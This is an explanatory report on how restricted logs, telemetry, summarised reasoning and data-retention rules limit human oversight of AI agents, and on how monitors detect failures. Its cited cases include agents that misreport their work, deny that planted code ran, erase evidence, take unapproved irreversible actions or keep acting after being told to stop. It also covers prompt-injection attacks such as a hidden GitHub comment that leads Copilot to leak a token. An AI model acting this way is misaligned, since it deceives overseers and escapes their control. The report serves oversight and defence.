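# How restricted logs and status reports affect human oversight of AI agents

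## What people can see of a running AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's own software. It acts, reads the result and acts again, often with nobody watching each step, whereas a chatbot waits for the user after each answer. The people responsible for an agent therefore follow its work mainly through log files, dashboards and progress messages. Organisations limit what these channels record, show or keep to protect security, privacy and trade secrets and to reduce costs. These limits affect what a supervisor can notice, halt or explain afterwards.

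Several parties may each hold part of the record. The operator is the organisation or person that runs the agent and is responsible for supervising it. The developer trained the underlying model and often hosts it on its own servers. A tool provider, such as a credit bureau, maintains an outside system that the agent calls. The harness is the software around the model. It passes the model its context, carries out the tool calls the model requests, and can record both.

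### One tool call, step by step

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. Suppose one of these agents has read a client's application and needs a credit history before it can open the account. The bank runs the harness, and a developer hosts the model.

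The harness first assembles the context, which is everything the model will read before its next move: the bank's standing instructions, the application, the results of earlier tool calls and a list of available tools. The bank can store this text word for word, and so can the developer, whose servers receive it. However, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Visibility into AI Agents* that a company receiving such text may choose not to keep it, to respect users' privacy. Reviewers cannot establish from a stored context that the client's passport scan is genuine. Unless the harness labels each passage with its source, they also cannot distinguish the bank's instructions from a sentence that a stranger planted in an uploaded document, an attack called prompt injection.

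The model then generates text, which for many models begins with a chain of thought (reasoning text that precedes an action or answer). A structured request follows, to query the credit bureau about this name and date of birth. The developer has the full text first and decides how much to pass on. Some products display the whole chain of thought and others only a summary. Even the whole chain of thought may omit something that influenced the choice. If nobody recorded the reasoning, software can only infer it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, covers a tool called Watson that reconstructs candidate reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. An investigator would have to treat the result as a hypothesis.

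Next the harness checks that the agent may use the credit bureau, attaches the bank's credentials and sends the query. At this step the bank can record the tool's name, the arguments, the time, the permission that applied and any error code. But the harness can record only what passes through it. If the tool were a command line, one permitted command could start other programs that run outside the harness. AgentSight, also in the survey, captures such effects with probes in the operating system and at the point where the application encrypts its traffic. Wang and colleagues find that observing from outside usually gives less information about the agent's task, so someone still has to match what was observed to the internal record.

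The credit bureau looks up the client and returns a file. It logs the query, the credentials and the answer. The bank does not control this log, so the log can serve as an independent check. But the bureau does not know what the bank will do with the file, and it may not know that software rather than a clerk made the query. The bureau's entry can be matched to the bank's only if both stored a common identifier. According to the same survey, existing logging methods preserve such links between systems less consistently than they preserve local activity.

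Finally, the bank's staff see some output, perhaps a dashboard line that reads "credit check complete". The bank or the dashboard vendor can keep a history of these lines. A line that the harness generated from the bureau's response code shows that a response arrived, while a line that the model wrote shows only that the model produced those words.

Srikumar and Nguyen point out that even a bank willing to pay for complete logging would not have all of this data in one place, because different actors hold it and do not share it.

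### Logs, telemetry, transcripts and status channels

Four terms cover most of what the bank can collect.

- A **log** is a stored, time-ordered record of events. The credit query might take up one line, with a time, a tool name and a result code.
- **Telemetry** consists of measurements and events that the software sends out while the agent runs, for dashboards and alerts. Here the query adds one to a count of calls and a fraction of a second to an average response time.
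- A **transcript** is the full record of one agent run, with prompts, tool calls, results and, where available, reasoning. It would contain the client's name and the whole credit file.
- A **status channel** is any route by which a running agent or its harness tells people about progress, trouble or a need for approval.

Agent logs are usually semi-structured, combining fixed fields, such as the model's name and the order of the calls, with free text, such as questions and retrieved documents. The fixed fields are easy to count and search, but the free text contains much of what a reviewer needs to judge a decision. In a bank, it also contains much of the client's private data.

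Status channels need particular care because agents often report their own status. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed specification for status messages, recommends that an agent's state should not depend only on its self-report. If a supervising program finds that the agent has crashed, that finding overrides the agent's last message. If another agent reports repeated timeouts, the server keeps the self-reported health but must publish the conflicting observation beside it. A human operator can clear a restriction imposed by a guardrail (software that screens the agent's output), but the guardrail cannot clear a human's restriction.

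### Outputs, actions and authority

This caution is needed because a record of outputs (what the model wrote) can differ from a record of actions (what the agent did to files, accounts and other systems). *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent named Ash that reset an email account and then claimed to have deleted a secret, though the data remained directly recoverable. The paper warns that such a message becomes a false record of the system's state, which people or software may rely on in later decisions. At the bank, an unfounded "identity verified" could enter the context for the next step and lead to an account being opened.

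*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of test runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. The agent's own context contradicted the claims of completeness, so an operator could have caught them with the transcript, but not with the final report alone.

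Sometimes a transcript is not enough either. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) placed agents in workspaces where a planted file could take the place of a legitimate software module and run unwanted code. The code ran in 62 trials, and the agents' final reports mentioned the security issue in 13 of them. Three of those reports denied that the code had run, although independent environment logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. Some agents had also deleted or overwritten the marker that the code left in the workspace, so only the separate file-system history could reliably show whether it had run.

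These are staged tests, and their rates do not carry over to ordinary work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified users' accounts of failed delegation in everyday use and put 679 of them (10.3%) in the category of agents misrepresenting the actions they had performed. Because this is a share of reported failures, it is weak evidence of how often agents misreport in general.

A log can show that every action succeeded even though the job is unfinished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The change request it was meant to update drew on a contributor's separate copy of the project, but the agent had uploaded to the main project. Every entry in an action log would have been accurate, so a reviewer would have had to compare the log with the original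 request to find the mistake.

Audit logs may also fail to show that an action was unauthorized. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and the American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber security agencies, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments, a pattern security specialists call a "confused deputy". Because the changes and payments are made under a trusted identity, the logs look legitimate and the attack is detected late.

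The same gap can open without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while working on a task for its user. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. In its notice on the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that a person review, approve and monitor agent actions.

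For the bank, an entry showing that the agent opened an account with valid credentials does not establish that anyone entitled to approve the account did so. A record of authority would include who delegated the task, the limits of the delegation and any approval of this account. Wang and colleagues found that logging methods record permissions and reasoning less often than inputs, outputs and running data. They explain that software can observe a tool call directly, but somebody has to deliberately attach the permission to it.

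### Detecting, intervening and reconstructing

Supervisors use these records for three tasks, each with different requirements. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to consider live monitoring, alerts for anomalous behaviour, logs of actions and outcomes, and mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent. These measures relate to all three tasks.

Detecting a failure requires a timely signal and a monitor, meaning a person, a rule or a second model that reads the records to flag problems. Srikumar and Nguyen recount that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Even a perfect log would have shortened the exposure only if a person or program had been reading it during those two hours.

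To intervene, people need a way to stop the agent, the authority to use it, and enough time before the action becomes irreversible. The bank's staff can easily reject a pending application, but stopping the agent helps much less once the account is open and the client has moved money through it.

To reconstruct what happened, investigators need records that are complete, trustworthy and still available. Trustworthiness depends partly on the agent's own permissions, because a log that the agent can edit is weak evidence of what it did. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an agent that installs software patches has broad write access to company devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both, destroying the evidence.

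A monitoring system can serve one task well and fail at another. A bank that stores an agent's full transcripts but reads them only once a quarter can explain a bad account in detail but will rarely prevent one. If a filter checks each action but keeps no records, it may block the bad account and leave investigators unable to learn what led to it.

### The proposal of 2024 and practice by 2026

Much of the discussion of these problems starts from the paper by Chan and colleagues. They define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and they examine three ways to obtain it. They focus on the "deployer", the company that runs an agent and serves it to users, because it can already see the agent's inputs and outputs. In the bank example, the bank and the developer that hosts the model split this role.

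An **agent identifier** shows other parties that an agent is involved, and possibly which one. It could be a watermark on an image or a short header on a request to a tool provider. The deployer can attach an "agent card" with details such as the agent's permissions, the results of safety tests on the underlying model, and the people and companies behind it. The credit bureau could use the identifier to refuse agents that do not meet its security standards, or to report a suspicious agent to the company that runs it.

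**Real-time monitoring** checks activity as it happens, so that the deployer can flag or block it. The paper suggests pausing an unusually large transaction until the user confirms it, much as banks suspend accounts when they suspect fraud. Real-time monitoring does not require stored logs. For example, a messaging service can delete abusive messages automatically without keeping a chat history. This monitoring suits clear violations, such as using a forbidden tool or exceeding a spending cap, but it can miss harm visible only across many agents or over a long period.

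**Activity logs** can help people find problems that emerge only over time. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff, whose bias might show only after many decisions. People may therefore need to keep logs after the agent stops running. Chan and colleagues suggest matching the level of detail to the risk, since more detailed logs cost more, take more expertise to analyse and reveal more about users.

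*Visibility into AI Agents* does not call for immediate adoption of its proposals, and it acknowledges a large gap in them, since an organisation that runs a downloadable model on its own hardware has no outside deployer to watch it. Cloud companies or tool providers could demand identifiers and monitoring as a condition of service, but this would give them considerable power over users. Chan's summary of the paper, which has the same title, adds that information does not reduce risk until someone has an effective process for acting on it. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, adopts visibility as a principle for law but doubts that conventional monitoring will be effective when agents make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

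*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025.

| What the documentation showed | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Detailed action traces with visible chain of thought | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
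| Autonomous operation with no documented way to stop it | 4 |
| No documented default practice of disclosing that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| Published, stable identification strings and network addresses | 7 |
| Cryptographic signatures on the agent's web requests | 1 |

The index relies on public documents and correspondence with developers rather than product tests, so some agents may have functions that their developers never described. It found ways to stop an agent much more often than ways for outsiders to recognise one. Business platforms were the most poorly documented, and for many of them Staufer and colleagues could not establish whether customers can monitor individual runs. On some platforms, customers can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A bank that used such a platform to take on clients would have to halt the intake of all of them because of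 one doubtful application.

Standards were at an even earlier stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), to gather views on a possible demonstration project. NIST asked how organisations can make agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof, verifiable way, and how they can tie those actions to a human authorisation. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk by one of its authors (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's next steps were on the programme for November.

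## Why agent records are restricted

In its paper, NIST asks how to make agents record more of what they do. But the companies that build and run agents have reasons to record less. Chan and colleagues raised two of them, cost and users' privacy, but there are others.

### Passwords and personal data copied into logs

A harness that stores an agent's context also stores any sensitive data that the tools returned. Lee (2026), in *Securing AI Agents*, describes a support agent that retrieves a customer record to answer a billing question. An old notes field in the record contains a credit card number. The agent never uses the number, but it appears in full in the logged tool response, where anyone with access to the log can search for it. Passwords can end up in a log the same way, because an agent with broad file system access can open the files that hold them. At the bank, employees who have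 no right to open a client's credit file might be able to read it in the agent's transcript.

Lee recommends "metadata-first" logging, in which the software stores identifiers, classifications, decisions and times, and omits or masks content by default. Lee's sample record of a document retrieval includes the tool's name, a success code, the user's role, the document's classification ("internal") and a note that a filter found and masked personal data. It omits the user's question and the retrieved text.

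The record shows that the filter worked. But unless its trace identifier led to a fuller record elsewhere, a reviewer could not tell which document the agent had retrieved, whether it was the right one, or whether it contained planted instructions. Lee therefore claims too much in considering the record enough to reconstruct what happened.

### Planted text that misleads an AI reader

AI agents now read logs as well as write them, which opens another route for prompt injection. A sentence planted on a web page that one agent visits may reach a second agent through the log. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* warns that injected entries could steer an automated system toward the wrong action, though it reports no such attack.

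*What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026), a report from Kovrr, which sells AI governance software, describes a related attack disclosed by the security firm Orca. A comment invisible to human reviewers, placed in a GitHub issue, directed GitHub's Copilot agent to check out a prepared code change and leak an access token that gave full write access to the repository.

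An organisation can protect an AI reader from planted text by passing it only fixed fields, such as tool names, times and result codes, and withholding the free text. But this hides the planted text, which is the best evidence of the attack. Kovrr points out that Copilot's telemetry for the step in question would show a tool call and a completed status, just as it would for a harmless change. A monitor restricted to those fields would have no reason to flag the step.

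### Logs that show an intruder how the defences work

Logs often describe an organisation's controls in as much detail as the agent's behaviour. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can send a customer a record of each run. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, this record includes the sandbox settings (the limits on which files and networks the agent can reach) and the approval policy. It also shows whether the harness allowed each tool call, and whether that decision came from a person or from the configuration.

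A supervisor needs the logs to see whether a person approved a command or a standing permission allowed it. An intruder could use the same logs to learn which commands run without human review, and then use only those. Without the logs, an intruder would have to find these commands by trial and error, which gives defenders a chance to notice the attempts. This threat is inferred from what the logs contain, and Kovrr and Lee report no case of it.

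The usual restriction is to close the logs to most readers. Lee recommends giving each person the least access that their work requires and keeping an unalterable record of every search. This would not hinder the bank's security team, but the employee who supervises the onboarding agent day to day might not be able to find out why the harness blocked a credit check, and an outside auditor might have to rely on the bank's own account of its controls.

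### Reasoning hidden from competitors

A company that collects enough of a rival model's output can train its own model on that output, a practice known as distillation. Reasoning text is especially useful for this because it shows intermediate steps as well as answers.

*Preserved thinking* gives distillation as the reason for a restriction on Anthropic's API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model. On Claude Opus 5.5 and several other models, customers with new API accounts can no longer change the messages, tools or standing instructions around a block of reasoning during a conversation. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the restriction applies to every API account. Anthropic acknowledges that these changes have legitimate uses.

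Anthropic's documentation states that the reasoning text its API returns is "never the raw chain of thought". Customers get a summary or, under the setting that is now the default on many models, an empty field, and they pay the same in both cases. Codex also uses reasoning summaries, which its users can switch off.

A changed default can remove reasoning from a supervisor's view without warning. A developer writing on DEV Community found that Claude Opus 4.6 had returned summaries of its reasoning by default, but Opus 4.7 returned an empty field and no error message. The developer noticed because one of their applications had a panel that displayed Claude's reasoning. If the bank's dashboard had such a panel, staff might think a blank one meant that the model had not reasoned.

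Records are also restricted for reasons other than secrecy. A third-party guide by All Things How describes the empty reasoning field as a way to make answers appear sooner, since the server no longer has to stream the reasoning first. Lee advises against logging raw chains of thought because they are hard to interpret and may contain sensitive data. Whatever the motive, a supervisor with only a summary cannot check it against the original, and monitors that search reasoning for signs of misconduct have less of it to examine.

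### Contracts under which the developer stores nothing

Once a client's credit file is on the developer's servers, the developer's staff could read it or an intruder could steal it. Some customers therefore negotiate "zero data retention". In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request.

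Under such a contract, the developer can no longer look back over a series of requests. OpenAI's existing safety checks for these customers evaluate each interaction separately. An OpenAI executive quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) says this can miss someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* adds the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards.

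The same blind spot affects oversight of agents that nobody is misusing. OpenAI mentions an agent that continues to act after its user has told it to stop. To recognise this, a monitor has to see both the instruction and the later actions.

In June 2026 Anthropic decided that it could not accept this loss for its most capable models, which it calls "covered models". It began keeping their prompts and outputs for 30 days, and required customers with zero-retention agreements to accept this in order to use the models. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic expected the decision to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". By default none of its staff can read the retained text, but a small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled route, for instance after an automated system flags it.

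OpenAI took the opposite position in August, when it previewed a system meant to find patterns across interactions without showing the content to its staff. The two companies' positions have since become more similar. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explained in November that eligible customers can use zero retention with the Fable models for their own internal applications until that system is ready. OpenAI now reserves the right in its API documentation to make particular models ineligible for zero retention for specific customers, after notifying them in writing.

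The table lists the main retention periods from both companies' documentation. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the periods for its ordinary models and for flagged content, and its *API and data retention* gives those for its hosted agents.

| Data | How long the developer keeps it | Does zero retention apply? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API: logs for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days, longer if law or protection from harm requires it | Yes, for approved customers |
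| OpenAI Responses API: saved responses | At least 30 days by default | Yes, for approved customers |
| OpenAI agents API: saved agent data | Until deletion | No |
| Anthropic API: most models | Up to 30 days | Yes, by agreement |
| Anthropic API: covered models | At least 30 days | For eligible customers, temporarily, on Fable models |
| Anthropic Managed Agents: transcripts | Until the customer deletes them | No |
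| Anthropic: content flagged as a policy violation | Up to 2 years, and safety scores up to 7 years | No, flagged content is an exception |

Zero-retention agreements mainly cover single requests and responses. They don't cover products for running multi-step agents on the developer's servers, because those agents need stored state. A bank with a zero-retention agreement that used Anthropic's hosted agents would still leave complete transcripts on Anthropic's servers until the bank deleted them.

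Providers also keep some records where the agreement does apply. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI still logs administrative events, such as changes to users and access keys, but these logs do not contain prompts or responses. The bank could use them to find out who created the agent's access key, but not what the agent did with it.

These contracts limit only the developer's copy, so the bank can still keep a full record of its own. But it may have been relying on the developer to keep that record. Anthropic's Compliance API, for example, gives organisations access to transcripts of sessions on employees' machines and stores them for six years by default. Anthropic says the API does not capture these sessions under a zero-retention agreement. A bank that signed one to protect its clients would therefore lose this archive and have to set up its own.

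### Restrictions that save money

Help Net Security reports on a 2026 survey by the software company Dynatrace of 450 senior IT leaders at large enterprises. Half of the organisations drop or never collect an average of 86% of their logs, even after filtering and aggregation. Two thirds said their log management costs more than it is worth. The enterprises spent an average of nearly $2.5 million each per year on logging tools. Those running AI workloads reported a sharp rise in the volume of their logs and telemetry over the past year.

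Dynatrace sells logging and monitoring software, and RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* lists it among commercial products for monitoring AI agents. Dynatrace gains if companies conclude that their present tools cost too much and lose evidence. The survey also covers logs of every kind, most of which presumably have nothing to do with agents. The discarded 86% of log volume may hold less than 86% of the useful information, because teams often discard entries they judge repetitive. The survey is reasonable evidence that large companies deliberately discard logs on a large scale, but weak evidence of how much they discard from agents.

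According to Help Net Security, the people who decide which log entries to drop usually work in platform engineering, observability or cost control, and they have to meet spending targets. Security staff may learn of the decision only when they look for an entry that no longer exists.

Sampling, which means keeping only a fraction of events, is a sensible way to reduce logging for ordinary software but can fail for agents. Kovrr cites Dapper, a Google tracing system described in 2010, which kept one trace in 1,024. Engineers can still find a recurring slowdown at that rate, because a later sample will catch it, but an agent's single unauthorised payment would have about a 0.1% chance of being recorded. If the system sampled at random, the agent would have to make about 710 such payments before the chance of recording at least one reached 50%.

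Records can be restricted by default for both security and practical reasons. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for telemetry, and its conventions specify what software should record. An older version advised against capturing users' input and models' output by default. Its reasons included sensitive data, very large contexts and the strain of sending so much text.

The details of a default sometimes reveal its purpose. When Codex exports events, it records the length of each prompt but omits the text. Most prompts are short and take little space to store, so the motive is probably confidentiality. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cuts off long passages at 60 KB for a technical reason. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that many receiving systems accept no more than 64 KB in one field.

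The reason for restricting a record affects how an organisation can handle it. A bank worried about privacy can keep a transcript and limit who can read it, but a bank worried about storage costs has to shrink or delete it.

### What the software records by default

OpenTelemetry's current *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* keeps message content out of telemetry by default. Software must record the type of operation and should record details such as the model's name and the number of tokens (the units of text that models process). Input messages, output messages, system instructions and tool definitions are all "Opt-In", so someone has to switch them on. The document warns that input and output messages are likely to contain sensitive information, and it advises against recording tool definitions by default because of their size.

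These conventions are still in development and may change. Kovrr also searched the conventions' 67 attributes for AI models and tools and found none that records an approval, a permission or any other human decision. Four of the five coding agents that Kovrr tested did record approvals, but under their own attribute names. A company that kept only the standard attributes would discard these approvals, which make up much of the record of authority that a supervisor needs.

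Claude Code sends no telemetry to a customer's own systems until someone enables it. Even then, the telemetry excludes prompts, responses, shell commands, tool inputs and tool outputs unless the customer turns on several other settings. One of these settings exports complete requests and responses, including the whole conversation history.

Codex does not export events by default either. If a customer enables the export, it hides the text of prompts but includes a snippet of each tool's output, so a password that a command prints could still reach the log. Codex also sends anonymous usage data to OpenAI unless the user opts out. With the default settings, OpenAI therefore receives some measurements of how a company uses Codex, while the company's own monitoring system receives no data from Codex.

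OpenAI's advice on running Codex differs from this default. An example configuration for security teams turns on prompt logging. OpenAI explains that ordinary security logs show that a process started or a file changed, but defenders still have to work out why Codex did it and what the user intended.

Software also does not always follow its documented defaults. Kovrr ran five coding agents on the same task, in six sessions, and captured their telemetry. According to its documentation, GitHub's Copilot CLI would disable the export rather than send data over an unencrypted connection, but it sent 407 KB over one, including the text of prompts, and logged no warning. Anthropic's Claude Cowork was documented as including prompts by default, but it included them in one version of the application and redacted them in another. The test was small and Kovrr sells a related product, but one such discrepancy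 is enough to show that customers should check what telemetry they receive.

An individual employee may also be able to switch the records off. All five agents read their telemetry settings from a file or variable that the employee controls, and Kovrr notes that an agent with telemetry disabled looks just like an agent that nobody used that week. Administrators can impose settings on Claude Code centrally, but if they fix only where the data is sent, an employee can still turn off one type of record, such as the event log. To prevent this, administrators must also lock that setting.

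### Which restrictions people can reverse

These practices amount to seven kinds of restriction, which differ in whether someone can recover the missing information after an incident.

| Restriction | Example | Can someone reverse it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Never collected | A company leaves Claude Code's telemetry off | No |
| Content stripped | Codex exports the length of a prompt without its text | Only if someone kept the original |
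| Summarised | Anthropic's API returns a summary of the reasoning | Only if the developer kept the original |
| Sampled | Dapper kept one trace in 1,024 | No, for the events it dropped |
| Delayed | Claude Code sends out measurements once a minute | The data arrive, but too late for some decisions |
| Closed to some readers | Most Anthropic staff cannot open retained prompts | Yes, as long as the data exist |
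| Deleted early | Anthropic deletes ordinary API text within 30 days | No, unless another copy exists |

Changing a setting after an incident improves only the records of later runs. If the bank turns on full logging the day after its agent opens a bad account, it will learn nothing more about that account from the new logs.

Whether stripped content can be recovered depends on the design. Lee describes a rule that replaces every card number with # symbols before the data leave the collecting software, so nobody can restore the numbers from the log. With tokenisation, which Lee also mentions, the software replaces the number with a stand-in code, and an organisation can keep the list that matches codes to numbers in a more secure place. Sometimes a second copy survives by accident. For example, Codex can keep a history file on the user's machine, so an investigator might find a prompt there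 that the export left out.

The obstacle with hidden reasoning is that customers can't read the original. All Things How states that the API returns an encrypted signature alongside the empty field, and that this signature carries the full reasoning so the model can use it in later turns. If this is right, customers may be storing reasoning that they can't read without Anthropic's help.

Encryption can also let one party read a record while keeping it from another. In one version of OpenAI's new monitoring system, OpenAI stores the content but only the customer has the keys. The customer can show the text to an investigator at any time, but OpenAI's staff cannot read it, even when the system flags it. If the customer lost or destroyed the keys, the text would be permanently unreadable.

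Delay does little harm to a later investigation if the data eventually arrive. By default, Claude Code sends events every five seconds and measurements every sixty. Codex sends events in batches and sends the rest when it shuts down, so a crash might destroy the last few, which are often the ones an investigator most wants.

Deletion matters most for failures that people discover slowly. Help Net Security notes that an intrusion can go unnoticed for weeks or months. If the bank reviewed its agent's work once a quarter and relied on copies that a developer keeps for 30 days, about two thirds of the quarter's transcripts would be gone before the review.

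## Detecting failures from incomplete records

Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can stop or investigate the agent. At the bank, a fixed rule might flag any account opened without a credit check, or a second AI model might read each run's record and give it a suspicion score. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alert, and a person has to decide how to respond. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's internal monitoring of the model pages staff who can stop the work.

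### How missing records change the alerts

Two rates describe how well a monitor performs. The hit rate is the share of real failures that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound runs that it flags. Suppose the bank's agent handles 1,000 applications a day and makes a serious mistake in 10 of them. A monitor with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% would raise 9 correct alerts and about 50 false ones. The bank could try to catch the tenth mistake by lowering the monitor's alert threshold, but its staff would then have more false alarms to check.

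Incomplete records make faulty runs harder to distinguish from sound ones, which worsens the trade-off between catching failures and avoiding false alarms. If the hit rate fell to 60% and the false alarm rate rose to 10%, a day with 10 faulty runs and 990 sound ones would bring 6 correct alerts and 99 false ones.

If the harness never records an event, or sampling drops it, the event cannot trigger an alert, so the hit rate falls. Stripping content from the records can affect both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, because a monitor with only tool names and success codes cannot distinguish a credit check on the right client from one on a stranger with the same name. A summary may also leave out the one phrase that would have raised suspicion.

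False alarms also rise when the record of an approval is missing, because an authorised action then looks unauthorised. A similar problem arose in OpenAI's tests of whether Astra asks for confirmation before acting. The monitor could read only Astra's reasoning, so it could not see approvals that the user gave in later messages. When Astra relied on such an approval, the monitor's verdict differed from the grader's, although Astra had hidden nothing.

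Delayed records may leave the detection and false-alarm rates unchanged but still make alerts useless. For example, an alert about a mistaken payment can arrive after the money has left the account. Deleting records early hides slow failures, and it also removes the earlier runs that would show whether an odd-looking run is normal for the end of the month.

Restricting access to a record can exclude the people best placed to interpret it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra before its release and measured how often the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. At one setting, this happened in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not determine whether the rate had risen between that model and Astra.

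### Keeping 14% of events

The organisations that discard logs in Dynatrace's *The state of log management 2026* exclude 86% of their log data on average, which leaves 14%. Suppose the bank keeps the same share by sampling at random, and that a failure leaves five telltale events:

1. The agent reads an uploaded document that contains a planted instruction.
2. It asks the credit bureau about a different person.
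3. The bureau returns that person's file.
4. The agent records the client's identity as verified.
5. It opens the account.

If the software samples each event independently, each has a 0.14 chance of being kept and a 0.86 chance of being lost. The chance of losing all five is 0.86⁵, or about 47%, so the chance that at least one survives is about 53%. The chance that all five survive is 0.14⁵, or about 1 in 18,600.

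The software could instead keep or drop whole runs. The five events would then survive or disappear together, and every chance would be 14%.

| What survives | Events sampled independently | Whole runs kept or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five events | 53% | 14% |
| Two particular events, such as the query and the account opening | 2% | 14% |
| All five events | 0.005% | 14% |

The bank may need a record of only one event to notice the problem, since a query about the wrong person would be enough to make a reviewer suspicious. But it needs the events together to explain the problem, because the reviewer could not tell from the query alone whether a planted instruction, a typing error or a model error had caused it, or whether the agent had gone on to open an account.

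The difference grows when a failure recurs. If the same failure happened in ten runs, independent sampling would have a more than 99.9% chance of keeping at least one telltale event, but only about a 1 in 1,860 chance of keeping a complete set from any of the runs. If the bank sampled whole runs instead, it would have a 78% chance of keeping at least one of the ten failures in full. Event sampling can therefore work well for detecting recurring problems but leave almost nothing to help diagnose them.

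The calculation assumes that events are kept at random and that one event is enough to raise an alert. Organisations often drop logs by type instead. If the bank discarded all tool replies to save space, it would lose the bureau's reply every time, however often the failure recurred. A monitor can detect some failures only by comparing two events, such as a user's instruction to stop and a later action by the agent. Independent sampling would keep both events only 2% of the time.

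Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much harder failures are to diagnose when records are missing. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems that answered research questions or repaired software. Experts marked the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step, after which the run could no longer recover. An AI model then tried to identify both from the records.

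| Records available to the AI model | Found the component | Found the decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata (such as the agents' setup and the system's design) | 57% | 23% |
| Without the inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Removing the inputs alone caused most of the loss in ability to find the faulty step. Without the inputs, a reviewer can't tell whether a component made a mistake or followed a bad instruction from an earlier component. Chen and colleagues also examined 184 failures from an older collection that stored only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably trace at least 21% of them to a source.

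The default telemetry settings described earlier remove more than this experiment did, since they leave out the text of outputs as well as inputs. Even with complete records, though, the AI model missed the decisive step in 70% of cases. The experts did not always agree on that step at first either.

Tests of monitors may measure whether they notice a failure without measuring whether they can explain it. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), for instance, tests whether AI monitors detect misbehaviour, but acknowledges that it does not test whether they can locate it in a long record. A good score would not show the bank that an alert will lead its staff to the cause.

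### Monitors that read outputs, actions or reasoning

An organisation that cannot keep everything has to decide which parts of the record matter most for detecting failures. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) provides the most extensive comparison of these parts. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. Monitorability depends on both the agent and the monitor, since some agents leave clearer records and some monitors read them better.

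OpenAI built 13 evaluations with a total of 24 test environments. In some, the researchers changed the task, for example by adding a hint, and tested whether the monitor could tell that the change had influenced the answer. In others, the monitor had to identify which steps the model had taken to solve a problem with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. In the rest, the monitor had to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether a coding agent had cheated to pass its tests.

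Much of this research uses a score called g-mean². As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains, it is the hit rate multiplied by the share of sound cases that the monitor leaves alone. The bank's first monitor would score 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86, and the one with poorer records would score 0.60 × 0.90, or 0.54. A monitor that flagged every case would score zero, as would one that flagged none, and one that flagged cases by coin toss would score 0.25.

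In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that read only actions and final outputs. Agents that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also let the monitors reason for longer when checking o4-mini, one of its models. The extra reasoning improved their results faster when they could read o4-mini's chain of thought, so hiding it also reduces the benefit of using a better monitor.

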